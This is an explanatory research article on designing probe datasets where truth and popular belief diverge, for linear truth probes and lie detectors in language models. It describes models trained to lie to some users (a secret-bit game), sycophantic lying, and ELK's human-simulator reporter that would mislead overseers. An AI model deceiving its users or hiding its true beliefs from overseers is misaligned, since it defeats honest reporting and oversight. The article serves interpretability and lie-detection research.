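# Constructing probe datasets where truth and human consensus come apart

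## What is a truth probe, and why might it be tracking consensus instead?

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether the statement the model is processing is true. Researchers want such a tool because a model can output a falsehood even when its internal state carries the correct answer, and a working probe would reveal the mismatch.

Researchers usually train these probes on statements whose truth or falsity nobody disputes, such as "Paris is in France." The true statements in such a dataset are also the ones people believe, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting general belief instead of truth. Telling the two apart requires statements that most people are wrong about.

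### Activations, probes and scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes a token's list from its current values and those of the tokens before it. These numbers are the model's activations. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains that information flows only forward through the text, so in "The earth is round", the activations at "round" can reflect the whole sentence but those at "The" cannot. Researchers therefore generally take the activations at the last word or the full stop, from a layer in the middle of the stack or later.

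Call that list of numbers *h*. A linear probe consists of a list of weights *w*, one for each activation, and a constant *b*. It computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

which means: multiply each activation by its weight, add up the products, then add *b*. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along it a statement lies. Hence the phrase "truth direction".

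To find *w*, a researcher needs statements labeled true or false. The usual method is logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026) fits its probes this way on 70% of each dataset and tests them on the other 30%. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed a simpler method, the mass-mean probe, which sets *w* to the difference between the average activation of the true statements and that of the false ones. Both methods use only activations and labels, so if some property other than truth reproduces the labels equally well, they can't distinguish it from truth.

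Accuracy, the share of statements a probe classifies correctly, depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false". Many studies therefore report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. With 100 true and 100 false statements there are 10,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.94 means that the true statement scores higher in about 9,400 of them. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value far below 0.5 means the probe has picked up something related to truth but tends to score false statements higher than true ones.

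### The city, number and translation sets

Early probes worked well on new topics but poorly on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann used Meta's LLaMA 30b model to rebuild a set of probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had designed. At the model's last layer, probes trained on other topics correctly classified 83% of a set of scientific statements. On negated versions of such statements, accuracy fell to 41%, worse than a coin toss. Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53%. The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in plain affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

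Marks and Tegmark built cleaner material, which became the standard of 2023 and has stayed in use since. Their main sets each follow one template:

- "The city of [city] is in [country]", for cities of more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries.
- "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", for common words. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted the ambiguous ones by hand.
- "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", for numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, leaving out multiples of ten. That makes 45 numbers and 1,980 ordered pairs per template.

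They also negated the city and translation statements with "not", and joined city statements with "and" or "or".

People began to speak of a truth direction because of transfer results, in which a probe is trained on one dataset and tested on another. On the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The two datasets share hardly any vocabulary, so word-spotting is an unlikely explanation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this by training a classifier on the wording alone, which scored 0.49 on the same transfer, compared with 0.97 for the published probes.

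Transfer failed in one case, when probes trained on plain city statements were tested on negated ones. They scored 0.75 in one model and 0.37 in the other. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China. That link is present in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China", but only the first is true. Training on both kinds of statement removes this ambiguity, and probes trained that way scored 0.96 and 0.99 on negated translation statements.

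Marks and Tegmark also added the probe's direction to the model's activations for false translation statements and checked whether the model then labelled them TRUE. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats them like true statements, a mass-mean direction from the city sets reached 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. So the direction causally affects the model's output. But a direction for "people believe this" might well have the same effect, since a model that labels statements by common belief would also answer TRUE.

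Studies from 2026 still use this material. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted its probe to the city and translation sets and their negations, with 354 statements from each, and got AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00 on held-out statements in 15 models. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reused their mass-mean probe, fitting it to their set of likely and unlikely text and testing it on their factual sets.

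### Truth and belief in the standard statements

"The city of Tokyo is in Japan" is an agreeing statement because it is true and practically everyone with an opinion on it believes it. "The city of Baghdad is in China" is also an agreeing statement because it is false and disbelieved. Bats can see, but the belief that they are blind is common enough to be proverbial. If most people believe this, "Bats are blind" is a diverging statement, and a truth-tracking probe should give it a low score while a belief-tracking probe should give it a high one.

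Consensus here means what most members of a stated population, called the reference population, would say about a statement at a stated time. The city set includes "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as a true statement. Most governments agree, but most adults in Russia, which annexed the city in 2014, would probably disagree. Consensus also changes over time. Sturgeon and colleagues use the sentence "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" as an example of something false today that Darwin would likely have endorsed. For a language model, the most relevant population may be the people who wrote its training text, but nobody can poll them.

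With that definition in hand, one can go through the standard sets and ask what fixed the labels.

| Set | Example and label | What fixed the label |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China." (false) | A geographical database |
| Translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." (false) | A word list, checked by a Spanish speaker |
| Number comparisons | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." (false) | Arithmetic |
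| CounterFact | "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish." (true) | A recorded fact, or a false variant of it |
| CommonClaim | "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable." (true) | Human labellers |

The first three sets consist almost entirely of agreeing statements because their filters exclude nearly everything on which people are commonly wrong. The filters keep statements about large cities, recognised countries and common words, which people get right. The filtering was sensible, because Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that the models were very likely to understand, and a probe cannot find the truth value of a fact the model never learned.

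CounterFact contains more obscure facts, on which most adults have no opinion. The few who do have one presumably got it from the kind of reference work that supplied the label, so their opinion and the label agree too. The same is true of the newer statements that *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) builds from the public database Wikidata. It fills one template per relation ("{h} was born in {t}") with the recorded object for the true statement and another subject's object for the false one. Since a table lookup decides the label, no human or model opinion enters at that step. This labels statements more cleanly, but it does not select for statements that people get wrong.

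CommonClaim has a deeper problem, which is that its "truth" labels themselves record a small consensus. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) asked contractors to mark model-written sentences as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. Marks and Tegmark then kept only the sentences marked true or false on which the labellers did not disagree. A probe that tracked common belief perfectly would score at least as well on this set as a probe that tracked truth, and better wherever the labellers shared a mistake. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) still uses Marks and Tegmark's version of the set.

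Negation helps separate truth from close association, but not from consensus. Someone who believes that Tokyo is in Japan also disbelieves that Tokyo is not in Japan, so inserting "not" reverses truth and consensus together. The number comparisons and the "and"/"or" sentences have the same limitation. Transfer across all of these sets is good evidence that the probe tracks something more general than wording or association, but a probe that tracked what people accept would transfer just as well.

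### Who raised the worry

In June 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann listed properties that a probe could have found instead of truth on the datasets they examined, including "true and commonly believed", "true or believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community". They argued that a probe that tracked any of these would have had impressive test scores.

They argue that supervised training needs statements researchers can label with confidence, so researchers must leave out contested and ambiguous claims and keep mostly what informed people agree on. Better curation removes some rival properties, but on their view it cannot remove all of them without making the labels unreliable. Wrong labels also tend to favour the rival, because when a label repeats a popular simplification, a probe that follows common belief scores higher than one that tracks truth. They give the example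 of "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", from Azaria and Mitchell's scientific set, and call it "not unambiguously true" (physiologists usually count balance and body position too).

Doing without labels does not avoid the difficulty. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022, looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Truth has this property, but Levinstein and Herrmann observe that other things do too. For any statement *x* and any property *P*,

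Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*) = 1.

If *P* is "most people believe it", the first term is the probability that *x* is both true and commonly believed. The identity alone does not show that a probe for this property would pass the test, because the second term is not quite the probability the probe would give to the negated sentence. But a pure consensus probe satisfies the requirement perfectly if everyone has an opinion on *x* and there is no tie, because a majority then believes either *x* or its negation, but not both.

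Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that, because they use simple, uncontroversial statements, they "cannot disambiguate truth from closely related features, such as 'commonly believed' or 'verifiable'". In an appendix, they add what educated people believe to this list. They do claim to have separated truth from how probable a text is. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, had the same problem while studying how preceding sentences change a probe's output. They left out texts that mention specific people, to avoid picking up those people's beliefs, but acknowledged that it is difficult to separate a model's "beliefs" from commonly held ones. They say their results are valuable whoever the beliefs belong to. That is reasonable for a study of context, but a lie detector would need to identify the model's own beliefs.

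Researchers still raise this complaint. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters who deny established facts, and found that many failed. It calls for training data in which truth is "decorrelated from confounding concepts". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls the underlying condition perfect aliasing, in which two candidate labels agree on every training example, so it is impossible to tell from the data which one the probe has learned.

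### The human simulator

Which property a probe tracks hardly matters for the location of Tokyo. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives a reason to care. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show. A second part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple scenarios in which they can see what happened.

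Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from watching the video. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera to keep showing it, the human simulator says the diamond is still there and the direct translator says it is gone, as the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrate. The two always agree on the training scenarios, so they have the same error and the training gives no reason to prefer the direct translator, which is the honest one. If the human labellers make any mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it copies them.

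A truth probe is a very simple reporter, and a probe that tracks consensus is a crude human simulator. The function *w* · *h* + *b* is far too simple to simulate anyone by itself, but it could use information the model has already computed. The model is trained to predict human writing, and information about what people believe is useful for that. If the activations already contain this information in a linearly decodable form, a linear probe only has to extract it.

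*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible mechanism for this. They trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model learned to separate the two linearly because doing so helped it predict what came next. In ordinary text, though, an error that most careful authors share also appears alongside true statements, so the same pressure could lead a model to place that error on the "true" side.

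A consensus probe would be accurate wherever people can already check the answer. It would fail on facts that the model has information about and people do not, such as a flaw that no reviewer has noticed. People want a truth probe for these cases, but a consensus probe would return the answer they would have given without it.

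## What must a dataset contain to separate truth from consensus?

A truth-tracking probe and a consensus-tracking probe give different answers only on diverging statements. A dataset therefore needs truths that most of the reference population rejects and falsehoods that most of it accepts, as well as ordinary agreeing statements for comparison. A dataset that fills all four combinations has a four-cell design. Take US adults as the reference population, and suppose that most of them do think bats are blind. Statements about bats can then fill every cell:

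| | Most people believe it | Most people disbelieve it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Bats can fly." | "Bats can see." |
| False | "Bats are blind." | "Bats lay eggs." |

Sturgeon and colleagues filled the same four cells for each of their historical characters, with 120 statements per cell. They treated the beliefs of the character's era as the consensus.

The design supports two experiments. In the divergence test, a researcher trains a probe on statements where truth and consensus agree, then tests it on statements where they differ. Ordinary probes learn from statements of the first kind, so this test shows what they track. In the four-cell fit, the researcher trains a probe on all four combinations of truth and consensus and tests it on topics left out of the training set. This shows whether a linear probe can detect truth independently of consensus.

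If a model fails the divergence test and passes the four-cell fit, its activations encode truth, but a probe trained on ordinary data does not find it. The four-cell fit is also more demanding, because the researcher has to know the truth about things most people get wrong. That is feasible for claims about bats but not for a flaw that no reviewer has noticed.

### Identical labels, identical probes

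If truth and consensus agree on every statement in a dataset, their labels are identical, which is the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu describes. A researcher who trains one probe on each set of labels, with the same method and activations, gets the same weights twice. Adding more statements of this kind doesn't help, since each one adds the same label to both sets.

Jayabahu also derives what happens where the labels are complements, as they are in the diverging cells. There, the pairs in which a true statement outscores a false one are exactly the pairs in which a disbelieved statement outscores a believed one. So for any fixed probe, on diverging statements,

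AUROC for truth + AUROC for consensus = 1.

A probe that scores 0.2 as a truth detector must score 0.8 as a consensus detector, and the second number is not extra evidence.

In Jayabahu's deception experiments, a system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for telling allies the true value and rivals the opposite value, so the rewarded answer matches the truth only on ally trials. The model replies with a letter, and the code that links letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

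The trained model, a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, answered falsely on every rival trial. A probe fitted to the true bit on ally trials alone had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the last layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still recover the truth from the model, although someone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the training had erased it.

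A probe trained on aliased labels may follow either one. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. In a simpler version of the game, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained under the system prompt in question and one under a different prompt. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. In the models where the last-layer probe ranked rival trials backwards, ally-trained probes at earlier layers had reached 1.000, so the result of a divergence test at a single layer could depend heavily on which layer is chosen.

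The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 does not show how much of the gain comes from breaking the alias. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples (700 against roughly 350), including rival trials with correct labels, and Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal amounts of data. The result does show that a linear probe can recover the bit, but the prompt contains the bit explicitly, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of it.

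In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But the models in that version lied to rivals only some of the time, and the ally-trained probes fell only to 0.374 and 0.285 at layer 40.

The game is only an analogy for truth and consensus. The secret bit stands for truth, the prescribed answer for consensus, and ally trials for statements where the two agree. The argument about labels and the sum of the AUROCs hold in both settings because they are arithmetic. The size of the effect may differ, because the last layer in the game has to represent the answer the model is about to give, while nothing comparable forces a model to represent consensus strongly at the end of "Bats are blind."

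### A worked example

Suppose a probe's score is

score = *a* · truth + *b* · consensus + noise,

where truth is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, consensus is 1 for a believed statement and 0 for a disbelieved one, and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. The difference between two such scores has standard deviation √2, so the AUROC for two groups is Φ(gap/√2), where the gap is the difference between their average scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

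Among agreeing statements, true ones average *a* + *b* and false ones average 0. Among diverging statements, true ones average *a* and false ones average *b*. Three probes whose weights add up to 4 compare as follows.

| Truth weight *a* | Consensus weight *b* | AUROC on agreeing statements | AUROC on diverging statements | AUROC on believed statements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
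| 2 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

These probes score about the same on the usual test sets but very differently on statements where truth and consensus diverge. The last column shows why a dataset needs disbelieved truths as well as popular falsehoods. Ordinary facts and common myths are true and false statements that people believe equally, so consensus doesn't help a probe distinguish them. The probe that gives consensus three times the weight of truth still scores 0.76 on this comparison, so it could be mistaken for a weak truth probe.

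An AUROC of 0.50 on diverging statements has two explanations. The probe may weigh truth and consensus equally, or the model may have no information about those facts, so that true and false statements get the same average score. In the first case, a four-cell fit can still find truth because it can choose new weights for the activations, but in the second, no probe can.

Sample size limits what a researcher can conclude from an AUROC near 0.50. For a probe that scores statements at random, the standard error of the AUROC is √((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)), with *m* true and *n* false statements. With 100 of each it is about 0.04, so an AUROC between roughly 0.42 and 0.58 is consistent with chance. With 25 of each it is about 0.08. The formula assumes that the statements are independent, but ten paraphrases of the bat myth provide little more information than one.

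### Why diverging statements alone also fail

Training only on statements where truth and consensus diverge does not solve the problem with agreeing statements. Every true statement in such a dataset is disbelieved and every false one is believed, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting what people reject. It would then classify "Bats lay eggs" as true because people reject it.

For mass-mean probes, which compare average activations, a short formula covers every mixture of cells. It is a simplified form of a model in Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*. If truth and consensus each shift the activations by a fixed amount, and the shifts add, then

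mass-mean direction = truth shift + *k* · consensus shift,

where *k* is the share of true statements that people believe minus the share of false statements that people believe. With agreeing statements only, *k* is 1. With diverging statements only, it is −1. It is 0 when people believe true and false statements equally often, and four cells of equal size are the simplest way to get there. If 90% of the statements in each class are agreeing ones, *k* is 0.8, so a sprinkling of misconceptions in a large ordinary dataset changes little.

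Equal cells leave one more shortcut to consider. Many false beliefs are famous for being false, and a model may recognise "Bats are blind" as the sort of sentence that appears in lists of myths. A probe could then follow consensus on ordinary statements and reverse it on trick items. Let *c* be 1 if people believe the statement and *t* be 1 if it is a trick item. The shortcut requires the score *uc* + *vt* + *k₀* to be positive in two cases and negative in two:

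- believed, ordinary (true): *u* + *k₀* > 0
- disbelieved, trick (true): *v* + *k₀* > 0
- disbelieved, ordinary (false): *k₀* < 0
- believed, trick (false): *u* + *v* + *k₀* < 0

Adding the first two lines gives *u* + *v* + 2*k₀* > 0, and adding the last two gives *u* + *v* + 2*k₀* < 0, so no weights can satisfy all four. The rule is an exclusive-or, true when exactly one of *c* and *t* is 1, and no linear readout of *c* and *t* alone can compute it. Jayabahu uses the same fact to rule out a probe that reads only the prescribed answer and the speaker's role.

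A linear readout of *c* and *t* can still get three of the four cells right, for 75% accuracy when the cells are the same size. Its AUROC over all four cells stays at 0.50, because the scores for true and false items are spread evenly around the same midpoint. Reporting accuracy for each cell reveals this shortcut, since the readout will get almost every item in one cell wrong.

The proof assumes that the activations do not already contain the exclusive-or as a direction of its own, but they may. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a small artificial network, cites an observation by Samuel Marks that such directions are common in models. In the study's own network, a plain feature and an exclusive-or were both linearly readable, but reading the exclusive-or took weights about 2.4 times as large overall. Probe training usually penalises large weights (regularisation), so it tends to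 favour the plain feature where both fit the labels. This penalty gives no guarantee in a four-cell fit, where consensus alone does not fit the labels. Including diverging statements that nothing marks as famous myths gives better protection.

### A four-cell design in use

Lu crossed correctness with the model's own verdict on its answers. That verdict is a different variable from public opinion but raises the same problem. Four instruction-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors, eight times each. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Lu kept only pairs on which the model gave a confident verdict both times (a probability of "yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3). Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before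 the model received the request for a verdict.

The cells that matter are right answers the model rejects and wrong answers it endorses. Lu fitted a mass-mean probe to correctness labels in one of two subjects and tested it on those cells in the other. In all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, the probe tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones. Its AUROCs were 0.567 to 0.874 for endorsement and therefore 0.126 to 0.433 for correctness. The training data included all four cells, but models usually endorse right answers more often than wrong ones, so *k* was presumably above zero.

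Lu then gave the four cells equal weight and computed separate directions for correctness and for the model's verdict. Across subjects, the verdict direction predicted verdicts with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441, all below chance. Even within a single subject, the correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight cases. Its scores still followed the verdict more closely than the right answer.

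This is a poor result for truth probes, but it does not transfer directly to consensus, because Lu's conflict cells contain only cases where the model confidently misjudges its own answer. A model that endorses 197 as the product of 14 and 14 may have no better information for a probe to find. In a consensus dataset, the useful diverging statements are the ones the model gets right and the public gets wrong. A researcher can identify these by asking the model about each statement and recording its answer as a third label. Lu also tested only probes built from differences between averages, and a probe with more freedom to choose its weights might do better.

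### Measuring what people believe

A four-cell design needs a consensus label for every statement. Researchers often supply this label by intuition, but surveys can measure consensus directly. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which tests whether language models can simulate people's susceptibility to misinformation, uses two existing sets of human judgements. In one, 409 participants each judged the same 100 claims, so the estimated share of believers for each claim has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. In the other, 318 participants judged three claims each, for a total of 954 judgements. If these were spread evenly over 100 claims, each claim would have fewer than ten judgements and a standard error of about 16 points, which is too large to tell whether a majority believes a contested claim.

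A consensus label can be wrong for reasons other than sampling error. Volunteers for an online study may differ from the population the label is supposed to describe, and people who have never thought about a claim will guess if the survey offers no "don't know" option. It is sensible to keep the percentage of people who agree with each claim, not just the majority verdict, so that later users can drop claims near 50%.

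The people who wrote the training text cannot be surveyed, but a researcher can count how often a claim appears in an open training corpus. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of counting for another purpose. It looked up short word sequences from its test statements in Dolma, the public training data of the OLMo models, and found that the counts correlated strongly with the probability OLMo assigned to the statements. This shows that counts measure familiarity well. They are a weaker measure of belief, because a page that debunks the claim "bats are blind" adds to its count just as a page that asserts it does. To estimate consensus from the counts, someone has to read a sample of the passages and record whether the writer endorses the claim.

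Asking a language model what people think is the cheapest option and sometimes the only practical one. Sturgeon and colleagues needed the views of people long dead, so they had one version of Anthropic's Claude write their statements and a later version audit them. But if the labeling model was trained on much the same text as the model under study, it may make the same mistakes about public opinion, and the two will agree even though both are wrong. Model answers are useful for drafting candidate statements, but a survey should confirm them if the population is living.

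Mistakes in the consensus label usually make a probe look better at detecting truth than it is. Suppose that one in five statements in each diverging cell belongs among the agreeing ones, because most people judge it correctly and the researcher assumed they didn't. In the worked example, the score of the probe with weights (1, 3) then rises from 0.08 to 0.33. The probe with weights (2, 2) rises from 0.50 to 0.65, which makes it look like a moderately good truth probe. The probe with weights (3, 1) barely changes, from 0.92 to 0.94.

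Mistakes in the truth label have the opposite effect. If one in five supposed myths is true and one in five supposed surprising truths is false, the (3, 1) probe falls from 0.92 to 0.67. Claims that experts still dispute can therefore make a good probe look like a consensus probe, and such disputes are most likely among statements where truth and consensus diverge.

### Text likelihood

Even with perfect labels, the cells can differ in other ways, and a probe can pick up properties that don't help the model with its task. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* gives an example from vision. A network learned to classify pictures of clothing in random colours, and a linear probe could decode the colour from the activations even though it was irrelevant to the task.

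The most serious confound is text likelihood, the probability a language model assigns to a piece of text. Marks and Tegmark measured how closely it follows truth in their datasets, using LLaMA-2-70B:

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 |

The values are negative because "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", and it makes the sentence false. A probe that tracked likelihood would do well on the plain statements but rank false negated statements above true ones.

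To see how such a probe behaves, Marks and Tegmark built a training set with no factual content. They used LLaMA-13B to generate passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. Probes trained to tell these endings apart were accurate on the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on other sets, especially those where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated. Probes trained on plain and negated city statements work on both kinds of set, so likelihood alone cannot explain their accuracy.

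The same control also weakens evidence from causal interventions. When Marks and Tegmark repeated their intervention on false translation statements with the mass-mean likelihood direction, its effect on the 13-billion-parameter model's labels was 0.70, compared with 0.85 for the truth direction from the city sets. A direction can therefore have a large causal effect on which statements a model labels true without being an accurate truth probe. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the likelihood direction's large effect may be due to the close link between truth and likelihood in the translation set.

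In a four-cell dataset, statements that match consensus will tend to have higher likelihood, because people write down what they believe. "Bats are blind" is probably a more likely sentence than "Bats can see", so a probe that fails the divergence test may be tracking likelihood rather than belief.

Unusual wording can also hurt a genuine truth probe. Haller and colleagues rewrote true and false statements with typos, odd word order, negation and translation into French or Spanish, and trained and tested probes on each version. They measured strangeness by perplexity, which is

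exp(−average log probability per token)

and rises as the text becomes less predictable. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROCs started at 0.96 or higher for simple true-or-false statements and fell as perplexity rose. If the surprising truths in a dataset use rarer words than the popular falsehoods, a drop in the probe's score may reflect the wording.

The cleanest remedy is to choose or rewrite statements until perplexity has a similar distribution in all four cells. Where that is impossible, a researcher can remove the part of the probe's score that likelihood predicts, as Lu did with a regression on average log probability and response length. This can overcorrect, since if a sentence is common because people believe it, removing likelihood also removes some of the consensus signal. Running a probe trained only on likelihood over the diverging cells is also useful, because it shows how much of the ordinary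 probe's ranking likelihood alone reproduces.

### Other confounds to balance

Popular errors are common in some topics, such as health and animal behaviour, and rare in others, such as the location of large cities. If the statements on which truth and consensus diverge come from one topic and those on which they agree come from another, a test of divergence also tests whether the probe transfers between topics. Ideally, each topic should supply statements for every cell, as in the bat example. Individual words should also be balanced between true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries for their false city statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" was not disproportionately likely to be true.

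Splitting the data by topic guards against a probe that memorises subjects, because a random split can put a statement about bats in the training set and a nearly identical one in the test set. But success on new topics doesn't guarantee success on new kinds of conflict. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that linear probes generalised well across most of the domains they tested, including empirical, logical and ethical statements. The probes failed on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and on lies in settings that invert the usual expectations.

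Differences in length are easy to overlook, but popular falsehoods tend to be shorter than their corrections, which tend to need a qualification. Lu matched the two conflict cells on token count as a check, and dataset builders can do the same when choosing statements.

Negation causes a subtler problem. Adding "not" to "Bats are blind" produces a disbelieved truth, so a single misconception can fill both diverging cells. But if every pair is made this way, "not" always marks the true statement, and a four-cell fit can learn the word. The dataset therefore also needs misconceptions whose false version is the negative one. "Platypuses are not venomous" is false, since the males have venomous spurs, and if most people believe it, the true and disbelieved version has no "not" in it. CommonClaim includes a version of this sentence that begins "Contrary to popular belief". Such phrases must be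 removed because they mark a statement as being at odds with consensus.

The familiarity of names matters for a similar reason. If the popular falsehoods are about Einstein and Napoleon and the surprising truths are about people few readers have heard of, a probe can separate them by fame. Using the same names in all four cells addresses this. The model may also not have learned the obscure facts, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.50 whatever the probe tracks. Asking the model about each fact helps identify the ones it hasn't learned.

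An easy way to check for several of these confounds at once is to train a classifier on the statements' wording, length, perplexity and presence of "not", without access to activations. The classifier should use the same training and test statements as the probe. If it can tell true from false statements in the diverging cells, the cells are not yet balanced, and a high probe score is weak evidence that the probe detects truth.

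## How well do popular misconceptions separate them?

Popular misconceptions are the obvious source of statements on which truth and consensus differ, since many people believe them and reference works contradict them. But it is hard to show that most people believe a given myth, and that a probe's score on it reflects truth or belief rather than the way people write about myths.

### Building a misconception set

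A list of myths fills only one cell of a four-cell design, the falsehoods that people believe. The other three need statements on the same topic, and the planet Mercury provides a neat example. It turns so slowly that about 176 Earth days pass between one sunrise and the next, while its year lasts only 88. If most people assume that a year is longer than a day on any planet, the cells fill like this:

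| | Most people believe it | Most people disbelieve it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "A year on Earth lasts longer than a day on Earth." | "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury." |
| False | "A year on Mercury lasts longer than a day on Mercury." | "A day on Earth lasts longer than a year on Earth." |

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) uses the true sentence about Mercury as a test item. Swapping "day" and "year" gives the false one, so the two have the same words and length, and neither contains "not". However, both believed sentences in the table mention the year first, so a probe could follow belief using word order alone. Adding the same four comparisons with "is shorter than" fixes this, because the believed sentences among them mention the day first.

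Many misconceptions don't come with a matching true statement. For "Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis", the researcher has to write one by hand and compare its length and wording with the myth's.

The Earth sentences are there because probe scores vary by topic. Suppose a probe gives 3.0 to the true sentence about Earth and 0.0 to the false one, and 1.2 to the true sentence about Mercury and 1.8 to the false one. Then

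truth effect = (3.0 + 1.2)/2 − (1.8 + 0.0)/2 = 1.2

consensus effect = (3.0 + 1.8)/2 − (1.2 + 0.0)/2 = 1.8

If every sentence about planets scored five points higher, neither result would change. Without the Earth sentences, the researcher would know only that the Mercury falsehood scored 0.6 higher than the Mercury truth. That is the difference between the two effects, so the researcher couldn't tell how large either one was.

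### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known collection of misconceptions, tests what models write. Its 817 questions span 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote them to provoke what they call imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. They judge answers by literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even though it is true within astrology.

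TruthfulQA started with questions that some people would answer falsely and tested them on GPT-3-175B, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. It dropped the questions that the model consistently got right over several random samples, which left 437. It added another 380 questions based on what the tests had shown about the model's errors, but didn't test these on the model. Each question has a set of true and false reference answers and a source, such as a Wikipedia page.

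In the main task, a model writes an answer and a human judge decides whether it asserts anything false, so "No comment" counts as truthful. The best setting in 2021, GPT-3-175B with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. The human figures were 94% and 87%.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but useless answer, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models fit their training text better and therefore reproduce its errors more faithfully. The questions may also exploit some oddity of GPT-3-175B, since they tested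 questions on that model while writing them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because model families they never used to filter questions showed the same trend. Larger models did better than smaller ones on ordinary trivia questions with the same syntax.

This is decent evidence that the outputs of those models followed what people write, but it leaves open what their activations encoded.

TruthfulQA also has no consensus labels. The 94% comes from one participant who answered 250 questions with internet access and about two minutes for each, so it measures what a careful person can look up rather than what most people believe. The writers chose questions that *some* people would answer falsely. Lin and colleagues print several false answers from GPT-3, including that the US government caused 9/11 and that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics. Most Americans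 would surely reject both, so the true answers to these questions are also the popular ones, and the questions supply agreeing statements.

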